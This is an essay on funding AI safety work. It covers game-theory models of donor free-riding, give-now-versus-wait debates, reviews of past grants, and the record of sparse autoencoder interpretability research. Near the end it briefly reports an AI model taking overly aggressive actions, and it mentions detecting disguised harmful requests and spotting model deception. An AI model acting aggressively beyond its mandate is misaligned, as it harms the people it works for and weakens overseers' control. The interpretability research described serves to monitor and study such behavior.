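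Ten donors acting separately stop when the probability that the agenda is sound falls to 0.25, just as a single donor would. Keller and colleagues proved that in the symmetric equilibrium the total amount of experimentation doesn't depend on the number of players. In this example, separate donors would abandon a sound agenda half the time, while ten cooperating donors would do so 9 percent of the time. Near the stopping point, a donor who pays for another experiment bears its whole cost but gets only a tenth of the benefit. When there are more donors, each also begins to hold back earlier, because there are more people to wait for.

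This version has no encouragement effect. Only a success can get the other players to resume, and a success already shows that the arm is good, so the player who had it gains nothing from what the others do afterward. Keller and Rady showed in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) that the effect returns when one success leaves some doubt. AI safety is surely closer to that case, because one good paper doesn't prove an agenda sound. Li (2021) also found, in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, that free-riding can fall substantially when players build on each other's discoveries as well as learning from them, because exploration by one then makes exploration more rewarding for the others.

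Keller and colleagues found that taking turns between experimenting and watching also helps, and that information arrives faster the more evenly players share the experimenting. But if the number of turns is finite, the player with the last turn stops experimenting at the same point as a player acting alone. If every player has infinitely many, ever smaller turns, the total amount of experimentation comes close to the efficient amount, but it still happens too slowly. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave one of two players a better technology for exploring, and again the equilibria differed only in how quickly the players learned.

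### When the first gift brings in others

In these models, paying first is a burden, but it can also be an advantage if the first donor's choice influences later donors. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, asked why charities announce large early gifts when standard theory predicted that announcements wouldn't increase total giving. She answered that donors learn about the charity's quality from the gift.

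In her model the charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. Only the first donor can pay to find out which. The second sees how much the first gave, but not whether the first investigated. A small gift is therefore weak evidence that the charity is good, because a donor who hadn't checked might give the same amount, hoping to draw others in. To be convincing, the gift has to be larger than an uninformed donor would be willing to make.

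In her equations, if each donor has $100 and both know that the charity is good, each gives $33, for a total of $67. When neither knows, each gives $11. When the first donor investigates and the charity announces the gift, the first donor gives about $43. The second gives a little less than $33, but the total rises to $71. So a good charity can raise more when its quality is uncertain than when everyone knows it, provided checking costs the first donor less than about $19. In *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003), the donors choose the order themselves. One possible outcome is that the informed donor gives first, the uninformed donor copies, and the total is higher than if both had given at the same time.

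James Andreoni's 1998 theory of fundraising applies even when all donors are equally informed. It concerns projects with a fixed cost, where anything less than the full amount achieves nothing (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2011, *Seeds to succeed*). Suppose the young group needs $100,000 to finish its next result, and four donors could each give $25,000. If each expects the others to hold back, each is right to hold back, because $25,000 would pay for only a month of work and produce no result. An announced gift of $75,000 solves this, since any one of the remaining donors can then provide the last $25,000. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* describes a field experiment that confirmed this prediction.

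Under both theories, a substantial gift is better than a token one, but even a $100,000 gift to the young group brings neither benefit unless other donors hear about it.

### How well the models fit AI safety

Most of these models have players of similar size, whereas in AI safety one funder provides over half the money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* notes that many organizations get as much as 80 percent of their funding from a single donor. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The more likely failure here is that everybody waits for Coefficient Giving. The foundation does have the most to gain from a good record, because a record guides all the money it gives afterward. The same $10,000 pilot also costs a funder with $1 million only 1 percent of its budget,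 instead of 10 percent. But a short-staffed funder can easily miss new organizations that need less than $250,000, and the young group needs $100,000. So if small donors leave a group of this size to the big funder, it may go unfunded.

Funders in AI safety also talk to each other, which the simple game rules out. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation advises more than 20 individual donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use the same procedure for evaluating applicants. These links make it easier for one donor to volunteer and for the others to know. But if ten donors follow the same adviser, their ten gifts provide no more information than one. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and is glad that the AI Safety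 Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making its own grants in that area.

An early gift can count for more or less depending on how a large funder reacts. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, to give about a dollar more, roughly doubling the outside gift's effect. If a large funder instead subtracts what others have given from its own grant, the early donor only saves that funder money. Before giving, a donor can ask the group or the funder which reaction to expect.

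In the models, everyone also agrees on what a success is worth, but AI safety funders often disagree. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches, while Macroscopic cares about the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. A donor who wants to know whether off-switches would work can't rely on Macroscopic to fund that research. Such disagreement makes waiting less tempting, and it makes other people's gifts less informative, since a gift may reflect the giver's values more than the group's quality.

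Many funders publish their grants but not what they learned from them. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied two players who see each other's choices but not the results. They found that players always experiment more when results are private than when they are public. A player who keeps going may have had a success, which keeps the other hopeful, so each has a reason to continue in order to keep the other experimenting. In equilibria where the players don't randomize, total experimentation without a success is at least the efficient amount and at most twice that. This suggests that AI safety donors who see a funder renew its grants may support a weak agenda for too long. The result may not carry over well, because foundations, unlike the players in the model, often don't know when they have succeeded.

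A lack of donations from others is probably weaker evidence against a group in AI safety than in Chamley and Gale's model, where every player who could invest has already considered it. A large funder may not have donated only because its staff were short of time, which can also explain funding gaps. A donor could therefore ask the group which funders have read its proposal and what they decided.

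The money expected from Anthropic's employees after the lock-up ends gives current donors another reason to wait. But those new donors will also want track records, and only groups that someone funds in the meantime will have one to show by mid-2027. *We need unhobbled donors* calls for funders who will support early-stage projects before the larger money arrives. In the worked example, a donor who funds a $10,000 pilot gives up 0.142 units of good, and the resulting record adds 0.42 units for every $100,000 that donors later use it to allocate. If other donors use the record to allocate $1 million, it adds 4.2 units, about thirty times what the first donor gave up.

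## What experts and donors say about waiting

Most of the comparisons in the worked example depended on how much a year of evidence improves the choice of grantee and on the retained value *d*. Several donors and donor advisers have published guesses about one or the other. Their guesses differ widely, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they were answering different questions.

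### The case for a ten-year wait

The most detailed attempt dates from October 2020. Founders Pledge, which advises its members on giving, imagined a member called Mary who has $1 million and cares about people regardless of where or when they live. She can give the money to the best opportunity available now, or put it in a fund that invests in the stock market for ten years and then gives to the best opportunity it can find. The model compares the two by multiplying three factors:

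impact of waiting / impact of giving now = financial returns × persistence × difference in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money will still go to high-impact work after ten years, given that its managers may lose it or change their values. The last factor is how the best opportunities Founders Pledge could find in ten years compare with the best it can find today.

Founders Pledge estimated a 70 percent chance that Mary would do more good by waiting than by giving now. It put the average ratio of good done by waiting to good done now at nine, with a 90 percent interval from 0.1 to almost 40.

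The 70 percent figure and the average of nine come from different parts of the model. Money in the stock market typically doubles in a decade, before inflation, and that alone makes waiting better in most cases. The average is high mainly because donors learn while they wait. The top 5 percent of outcomes, in which waiting does about 40 times as much good or more, account for at least two of the nine. Someone who doubts that donors will learn that much could accept the 70 percent and still think the average is far too high.

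The evidence on learning was a survey of experts, most of whom thought that exogenous learning would do more than anything else to raise the cost-effectiveness of giving over the decade, and that it would very probably outweigh the effect of more donors competing for the same opportunities. Many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement. *The best reason to give later* offers a reason for such optimism, which is that only a very small fraction of charitable opportunities have been rigorously assessed. But the experts weren't unanimous, and Founders Pledge warned of important limitations in the survey's sample and method. The survey also recorded what experts expected donors to learn, which may differ from what donors do learn.

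The same model gave lower ratios for other goals. For helping people alive today, the average was 2.1, with a 50 percent chance that waiting is better. For preventing animal suffering, it was 4.2, with a 60 percent chance. Founders Pledge thought the ratio for people alive today was low probably because development economists have studied that area for decades, so there is less left to learn.

Mary's choice leaves out what Founders Pledge calls investment-like giving, where a gift mainly makes more money or people available for the best opportunities later. Founders Pledge thought such gifts might grow as fast as investments or faster, and these gifts also benefit from what is learned later. A reader who commented on a draft said this possibility was the main reason he was still unsure about investing. Seed funding for a group that trains AI safety researchers closely resembles this kind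 of gift.

The model also fixes the wait at ten years, while a real investor can give whenever an unusually good opportunity appears, which Founders Pledge calls "watch then pounce". So a ratio below one wouldn't prove that Mary should give today, since a shorter or longer wait might still be better.

In its *Investing to give report* (2020), Founders Pledge recommended only that its members consider making waiting part of their giving, and did not claim with confidence that it was the better strategy. The organization tentatively planned an investment fund for 2021, which opened that year as the Patient Philanthropy Fund. The report now carries a note that the organization's overall views haven't changed, though some details may be out of date.

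For a donor to AI safety, the model lacks a separate factor for the chance that AI transforms the world before the ten years are up. If the donor adds an even chance that money stops mattering within the decade, the probability that waiting is better falls to 35 percent, but the average ratio is still 4.5. So short timelines alone don't overturn the result for a donor who cares about the average. To prefer giving now, that donor would also have to doubt the very large gains from learning or expect later money to do much less good.

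### An argument among AI company shareholders

By 2025, the question had become practical for people who worked at AI companies. In September of that year, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety often discuss such matters, urged shareholders in the leading AI developers to immediately sell and donate most of the shares they planned to give to AI safety.

The post put the AI safety community's wealth at tens of billions of dollars and its yearly spending at hundreds of millions. Once holders can sell their shares, spending will rise and each dollar will do less good. Many of these donors own the same stocks, so when one donor's shares do well, many others will also have more to give. AI shares will probably rise fastest if transformative AI arrives soon, which would leave the donors who gained the most with the least time to use the money.

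Another reason was that early gifts can grow. Organizations hire people, who then train others, and policy groups build relationships with lawmakers, which money can't buy quickly. The post estimated that AI safety advocates spent only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. It gave historical examples of growth from small beginnings, such as Social Security, but no measured rate, so it only assumed that early gifts grow about as fast as AI shares. The post also acknowledged that it was one-sided.

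Its forecast of much more money within one to two years has held up well so far. AI safety funding in 2026 is on course to be more than three times the 2025 total. But nearly half of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which already had most of that money. One commenter had been skeptical of the forecast for this reason, arguing that existing funders could probably have spent ten times as much already. The commenter concluded that they were held back by something other than a lack of wealth, such as caution or difficulty in expanding grantmaking.

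The main counterargument in the comments was that donors will be wiser in a year. The commenter who made it had put a good part of their wealth in a donor-advised fund the year before, and later concluded that the best opportunities were outside the tax-deductible charities such a fund can support. They expected to regret some of this year's choices too, but didn't think this outweighed the post's reasons for giving now.

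Another commenter illustrated the trade-off with made-up numbers. In the example, $1 given to a donor's favorite project today is worth as much as $1.70 given to it in a year. The donor may have found something much better by then, so $1.40 that can go anywhere is worth as much as $1.70 tied to the old favorite. The donor should therefore wait if investing the money will return more than 40 percent over the year. A donor who expected to learn nothing would need a return of more than 70 percent.

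These numbers imply that a year of learning makes the budget do about 21 percent more good, since 1.70 / 1.40 is 1.21. That is twice the 10.5 percent gain in the worked example, where waiting for the young group's record raised the expected good from 4 units to 4.42. With the smaller gain, the donor would need a return of 54 percent. With an ordinary return of 5 percent, learning would have to make the gift do 62 percent more good. So in this example, learning greatly lowers the required return, but a donor with ordinary investments should still give now.

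Several people responded to the argument that donors will be wiser later. One said that donors will be wiser in a year mostly because of the work the field does in the meantime, and that spending pays for this work. Another drew the opposite lesson from the donor-advised fund, saying that its owner might have noticed the better opportunities sooner if they had been trying to give the money away that year. A third agreed that donors would learn more, but thought new projects would by then have much less time to get going. This commenter advised uncertain donors to list the questions whose answers would radically change their plans, then fund work that could answer them.

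Someone also objected that the argument for waiting will work just as well next year and every year after, until it is too late. This is a fair objection to donors who are waiting only because they want to know more, but it is weaker against a donor who has set a date and named the result that would change the gift.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches donation opportunities, puts more weight on information than most of these commenters. He thinks that even within effective altruism, few opportunities are at least a fifth as good as the best. Almost all of his friends regret their past donations and wish they had saved the money until they knew more. If he is right, a donor who would otherwise fund an ordinary opportunity needs only about a 15 percent chance of finding one five times as good during the year to expect the 62 percent improvement.

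But he blames the gap on how donors hear about opportunities, and a donor might fix that by talking to a well-informed adviser this month. His friends' regret is also one-sided evidence, because donors can see when a past gift achieved little but will never find out what a gift they withheld would have done for a promising group that closed. A year of waiting also doesn't necessarily produce a track record that donors can interpret. Stein-Perlman points out elsewhere that evaluating a past grant is often no easier than evaluating an application.

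### Saving for an intelligence explosion

In 2026 the debate turned to much larger sums. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes far faster.

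They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. They also argue that money could still be useful after human-level AI arrives. If AI can fully replace human staff, they say, organizations will no longer be hard to expand, and a donor could buy research on biological defense or on the inner workings of AI models almost directly. Anyone who adapts faster than large institutions may find extraordinary bargains for a while. All this assumes that humans still control events at that point and have AI systems they can trust with the work.

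In a draft that Forethought shared with Manifund and a few others, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) reported that figure in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* and gave Manifund's own estimate of 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly from the reply's publication in August 2026 to the end of 2029, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5 percent a year and Manifund's to about 9 to 15 percent. Manifund published reasons for its range but no calculation.

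One reason against waiting was that later money would dilute the gift. Carol N imagines a donor who has $1 billion, half of all philanthropic funding this year, and could wait for it to grow tenfold. But future donors already own AI stocks, so the $100 billion a year they are waiting to give would also grow tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1 percent of the $1 trillion given each year. If the good a gift does is proportional to its share of all giving, the donor keeps only a fiftieth of the original impact. The example assumes both that rule and the $100 billion, but it shows why a donor can't decide whether to wait by looking at investment returns alone.

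Carol N also objects that by the time AI can run a foundation, humans will already have lost much of their influence. Carol N would therefore spend the money while people still have some power over the outcome.

The two sides are closer than one would guess from their percentages. MacAskill would still fund good opportunities today, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. He also thinks some of the best spending now helps donors give more, and more effectively, when it matters most. Carol N replies that much ordinary giving already does this, because a new organization needs time to work out what to do and to earn trust. A gift to the two researchers in the example could count as ordinary giving or as preparation for later giving. How much to spend now depends largely on how many such groups there are and how many of them will be useful later.

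In the comments, a reader quoted the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks saved money will come too late because humanity will either have lost by then or be winning, with plenty of funding. Carol N suggested that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Steering toward the best of them could then matter more than preventing a catastrophe, and how to do that may be clearer once the explosion is under way. This reason to save is weaker for a donor who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe.

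Forethought itself names two limits to the argument. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is likely because a billionaire who spends quickly runs out of good opportunities, while someone with $100,000 does not. MacAskill also worries that the whole argument may fail if expanding philanthropy well depends on learning from real events one after another, which AI labor can't speed up. Building a track record partly involves this kind of learning. AI might read the young group's papers in minutes, or even help write the next one, but it would still take a year to find out whether the two researchers can keep good staff that long.

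### Spreading gifts when the date is unknown

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) works out a rule for when to give from his own donor-advised fund. He filled the fund while working at a technology startup and now earns very little, so it may hold most of what he will ever give. He assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms everything (the singularity). If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts have time to compound and later ones benefit from better information.

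He doesn't know the date, so he divides the budget among the possible dates according to their probability and spreads each part evenly. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, half the money goes out at 20 percent a year and half at 10 percent. That means giving 15 percent of the budget in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. In general,

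share given in year *t* = sum, over every date *T* from *t* onward, of P(*T*) / *T*

where P(*T*) is the probability that the singularity comes in year *T*. With a median of seven years, Dickens gets about 20 percent in the first year and less as time goes on. He tried two shapes for the probabilities, and both gave a similar first-year figure. He also recommends recalculating before each gift, since every year without a singularity changes the odds.

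Three years at close to that rate would use up more than half the budget, slightly more than Manifund recommends and far more than MacAskill does. But Dickens got the 20 percent by assuming a seven-year median and an even split. He chose the even split because he wasn't sure whether early or late giving is better, so the model can't show which is better. It also leaves out investment returns and the possibility of a gradual transition.

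Oscar D, a commenter, thought the returns were too important to leave out and suggested expecting 50 to 100 percent a year from funds that bet on AI, based on their past results. Dickens, who assumes 5 percent after inflation, replied that stocks that have done especially well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterward, so anyone who expects the boom to continue needs a reason why today's prices don't already reflect it. Under the LessWrong commenter's 40 percent threshold, a donor would wait if they believed Oscar D's estimate and give now if they believed Dickens's.

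Spreading donations evenly across years also suits a large budget better than a small one. A fifth of $100,000 is $20,000, which would fund the young group for about 24 days. A small donor can't use up the good opportunities in any one year, so spreading gifts mainly protects against choosing the wrong year. A donor who only wants to do the most good on average would give everything in whichever year looks best.

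### How timelines change retained value

The seven-year median in Dickens's model is only an assumption, and the retained value *d* depends heavily on how much time is left. A donor who expects transformative AI in three years loses far more by waiting one year than a donor who expects it in 25 years.

Suppose a research result is useful in proportion to the years left for others to build on it. If *T* years remain, waiting one year keeps (*T* − 1) / *T* of a gift's value, or 1.05 times that if the money earns a 5 percent return. In the worked example, waiting was better only if *d* was above 0.905 when the group was certain to survive, or above 0.95 when it had a 50 percent chance of surviving.

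| Years left | Retained value *d* | If the group is certain to survive | If it has a 50% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.700 | Give now | Give now |
| 5 | 0.840 | Give now | Give now |
| 7 | 0.900 | Give now, narrowly | Give now |
| 10 | 0.945 | Wait | Give now, narrowly |
| 25 | 1.008 | Wait | Wait |

At Dickens's median of seven years, donating now and waiting are about equally good if the group will survive either way. At 25 years, the return on the money more than makes up for the lost time.

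A donor can weigh more than one forecast. Suppose there are either three years left or 25, and a gift today would do as much good in either case. If the group is certain to survive, the donor should give now if the three-year case is at least about 33 percent likely. If the group has an even chance of surviving, the threshold falls to 19 percent. So a donor who thinks the longer timeline is more likely may still have good reason to give now. Under Dickens's rule, a donor who found the two cases equally likely would give 19 percent of the budget in each of the first three years and 2 percent a year after that.

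If advanced AI arrives very soon, even a few months matter. Manifund (2026) concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. It cites a prediction in AI 2040, a forecast of how AI will develop, that the leading company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research.

### How later money changes it

New donors also matter because they affect how much a gift adds. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman considered dipping into his savings to give more. He had in mind a past mistake, not giving more to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding it. He thinks the most valuable gifts now are those that prepare an organization to use much larger sums, because programs take time to grow.

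Carol N's rule, under which a gift counts in proportion to its share of funding, gives a rough estimate of this effect. With a 5 percent investment return, *d* drops below 0.905 if funding for the cause grows by more than 16 percent in a year. If AI wealth adds $2 billion a year to the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to give AI safety in 2026, *d* is about 0.5. Even if the good done by an extra dollar falls only with the square root of total funding, *d* is 0.73. In both cases the donor should give now, whether or not AI progress continues.

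Readers raised several objections to Kaufman's argument. One gave a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would never go public, but it has since gone public. Another doubted that many employees would stay as generous once they were rich, which nobody can test until the employees can sell their shares. A third argued that large funders also expect the new money, so if they think a dollar will do less good next year, they should already be spending more this year, until the difference mostly disappears. Coefficient Giving has more than doubled its giving in 2026, so part of this adjustment has probably happened. Anthropic employees can't join in this earlier spending while most of their shares are locked up.

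A donor who waits can reduce the risk of dilution by choosing different investments. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy* argues that the donors concerned already have too much of their wealth in Anthropic, because an extra dollar will be worth less if the company outperforms other AI investments and makes them richer. Money held in something else is worth relatively more if Anthropic disappoints. The essay treats this as a secondary reason to sell, about a fifth as important as the chance of better returns elsewhere.

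Dilution also affects some groups much more than others. Stein-Perlman hopes that the Anthropic donors will eventually fund all the great opportunities among tax-deductible charities, and he focuses on evaluating other kinds, such as congressional campaigns. If the new money goes mostly to organizations with long records, a gift to an untested group might do about as much good next year as today, provided the group is still open. Before deciding to wait, a donor can therefore ask which of the groups they might fund next year are likely to attract the new donors.

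## What past AI safety grants and research agendas revealed, and how soon

The worked example used a guess of 0.7 for the chance that a strong group has a visible success within a year, and 0.3 for a weak group. Past grants provide better evidence, because a few funders wrote down what they expected before there were any results, and a few reviewers later checked what had happened.

### How well a foundation predicted its own grants

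Staff at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, often attached forecasts to the grants they recommended. One forecast was a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) analyzed the 743 forecasts that staff had scored as true or false by March 2022, across all of the foundation's causes.

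He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower averages are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.250. The foundation's staff averaged 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21 on a different set of questions.

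The score combines two abilities. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. *Resolution* measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster who says 50 percent about everything can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution at all. About half of the foundation's predictions came true, so the score breaks down roughly as

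0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 (calibration error) − 0.037 (resolution)

Calibration was good, except that only slightly more than half of the eight events with forecasts above 90 percent happened. Resolution was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would get the same figure by sorting events into two halves, if 69 percent of the events in one half and 31 percent in the other happened. Those rates are very close to the 0.7 and 0.3 in the worked example, so a grantmaker's forecast predicted a milestone about as well as the example assumed a year of results would predict an organization's quality.

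The foundation discovered about 85 percent of the variation in outcomes only after it had paid. A donor who waits hopes to learn this kind of thing before giving, but some of it may not require waiting. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that calibration comes from reflection and training, while resolution takes research into the particular case. A donor who researches one group for a weekend might therefore learn, before giving, some of what the foundation learned only afterward.

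The figures also have several weaknesses. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could choose easy questions or read an ambiguous result generously. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, probably because staff avoided the hardest long-range questions.

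The biggest limitation for a donor is that many of the forecasts were about milestones, such as hiring analysts within three months, rather than how much good the grant would do. A group can hire on time and still do useless research. These scores don't measure how well staff predict impact, though staff who find it hard to tell which grantees will meet their milestones probably can't predict impact much better.

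### Twenty-three grants, two years later

The Long-Term Future Fund made many of the speculative early grants in AI safety and related fields. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reports what became of 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars |
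|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, at least met expectations. Counting every grant in the last row as a success, the rate would be 74 percent. Sempere relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two forums, and he skipped five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The grants he could find little about were larger, averaging $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest.

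At first he took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. Waiting is less useful when successes can stay hidden. Suppose that, in the worked example, the donor never sees a quarter of all successes. The probability that the donor sees a success from the young group is then 0.525 if the group is strong and 0.225 if it is weak. A visible success still raises the chance that the group is strong from 0.3 to 0.5, but visible successes are rarer, so the record is worth 0.315 units instead of 0.42. A year without a visible success lowers that chance to 0.21 instead of 0.16.

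Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Sempere thought this fit a pattern in which people work on something for free, show that they can do it and later get paid. He noted that the pattern has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favors people who can afford to work unpaid. But it also means that donors can find some useful evidence before the first grant.

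Two of his examples show that even a clear result can leave much unknown. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His audience grew from about 20,000 views per video to an average of 107,000 over the next nine videos, at a cost of perhaps 7 cents a view, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. It was still unknown whether those viewers became researchers or donors. A community hub in Moscow received $50,000, survived and became financially independent. Sempere rated that as successful as expected, but found the case for its impact much the same as three years earlier, so knowing that the hub had survived didn't help much in judging whether it was worth funding.

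### Reviews since then

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the value of nine of the grants four years after they were made. Most of the researchers used two methods. They compared the grants in pairs, and they also compared each grant with a reference such as a year of a leading researcher's work. In many cases, the same researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap, so the *evaluation error* was clearly still large even with four years of results.

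After an hour's discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. They may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure, and Sempere counted the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy.

Many of them also thought most of the value came from a single grant. One initially assigned 71 percent of the total to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 21 percent to the runner-up and about 8 percent to the other seven combined. If value is that concentrated, the share of grants that succeed is a poor measure of a funder's results, and a donor would most want to know which group will be the outlier. Sempere's own favorable estimate for the Oxford grant rested mostly on the fact that its leader, Allan Dafoe, was later appointed to a senior strategy role at DeepMind, which a donor watching only for papers would have missed.

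The exercise took three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that evaluating every grant in effective altruism each year would take the equivalent of half to two full-time workers. During his 2021 review, he was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor its large donors had already done something similar for the fund's grants.

Funders' own reviews are more recent but less balanced. Manifund runs a *regranting* program, which gives selected people a budget to grant as they see fit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes six successes from 2023 and 2024, including the first money for Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, and a $190,000 grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models that became standard in its subfield. The six received about $741,000, while the whole program had given $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where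 regrantors give*. Because Manifund chose these examples for an appeal for funds, they show that a few grants were very successful, but not how often this happens.

In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Richardson picked out three regrants as especially good, one to two years after most of the money went out. Two of them, to Timaeus and to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, are also on the 2026 list, so the early signs of success held up in those cases. However, the same organization made both the 2025 and 2026 judgements, and Richardson called his own "low-confidence hot takes". The third regrant paid for a survey of AI safety research that came out on schedule but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and one of its funders was less sure it had been a good grant.

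The blog Astral Codex Ten has given about $3 million in two rounds to projects in many fields, including AI safety. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that many of the most successful grantees succeeded quickly, or at least got onto a promising track quickly. People with recognized credentials usually did better than small startups run by unknowns. When the blog's author had doubted at the outset that a clever idea would lead anywhere, he was right in almost every case and wished he had taken the doubt more seriously. These are one funder's impressions, but they suggest that a year is often long enough to spot a fast starter, and that a donor can act on some doubts without waiting.

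### Forecasts that come due in 2028

A donor in late 2026 can also look at forecasts for groups that are raising money now. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch applied the AI forecasting tool it sells to 18 AI safety proposals that were open on July 31, 2026. It forecast whether each group's new work would lead outsiders to put substantial money or effort into something publicly documented by the end of 2028. For example, two other organizations might build on a research group's methods. FutureSearch made three forecasts for each proposal, assuming that a donor gave none, part or all of the missing money.

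The comparison is meant to isolate the gift's effect. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that a simple forecast for funded projects would overstate this effect, because a donor's decision to give is also evidence that the project looked good. Other funders may also step in if the donor doesn't give.

The 18 proposals had an average chance of success of 33 percent with no gift and 47 percent if the donor gave the full amount requested. Half of them had less than a 50 percent chance even when fully funded. If these figures are roughly right, a group with no documented adoption after 29 months may well be typical, and a donor who looks for adoption after a year will usually find none.

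The forecasts are uncertain. FutureSearch had a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code, repeat three of them from the same starting information. For a campaign to sign up members of parliament, the agent gave 55 percent without the gift and FutureSearch gave 39. For a policy lab working on ways to verify AI training, the agent gave 28 percent and FutureSearch gave 11. These differences of 16 and 17 points are larger than the average effect of paying a group's whole request. FutureSearch reports that its tool does better than such agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2028.

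### Sparse autoencoders

Judging a whole research agenda usually takes longer than judging one grant. The sparse autoencoder agenda is a good test case because so much of the work was public.

A language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller AI system that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept a person could understand, such as a security risk. A reliable list of such features might let them see whether a model was being deceptive.

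The first exciting results from sparse autoencoders came in 2023, on very small models. By 2024, researchers were applying the method to much larger ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called it effective and introduced a better version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their team at Google DeepMind had made scaling up the method one of its two main goals.

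In March 2025 the same team reported that the method had failed a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data. They compared classifiers that used features from a sparse autoencoder with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

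The team moved its effort elsewhere and speculated that the field had over-invested. It didn't call the method useless, because the features had exposed flaws in the team's own dataset. The team also drew on other groups' findings that simpler methods did as well or better at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple alternatives could match even the method's apparent advantage in finding flawed data. In December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described how the DeepMind team, which he leads, had given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favor of work it could test on today's systems.

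As of 2026, the evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9 percent of those features. In July, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) still described them as the standard tool for the job, but questioned whether their features have any causal effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to investigate why its Mythos model sometimes took overly aggressive actions. Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code, and suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been restraining it.

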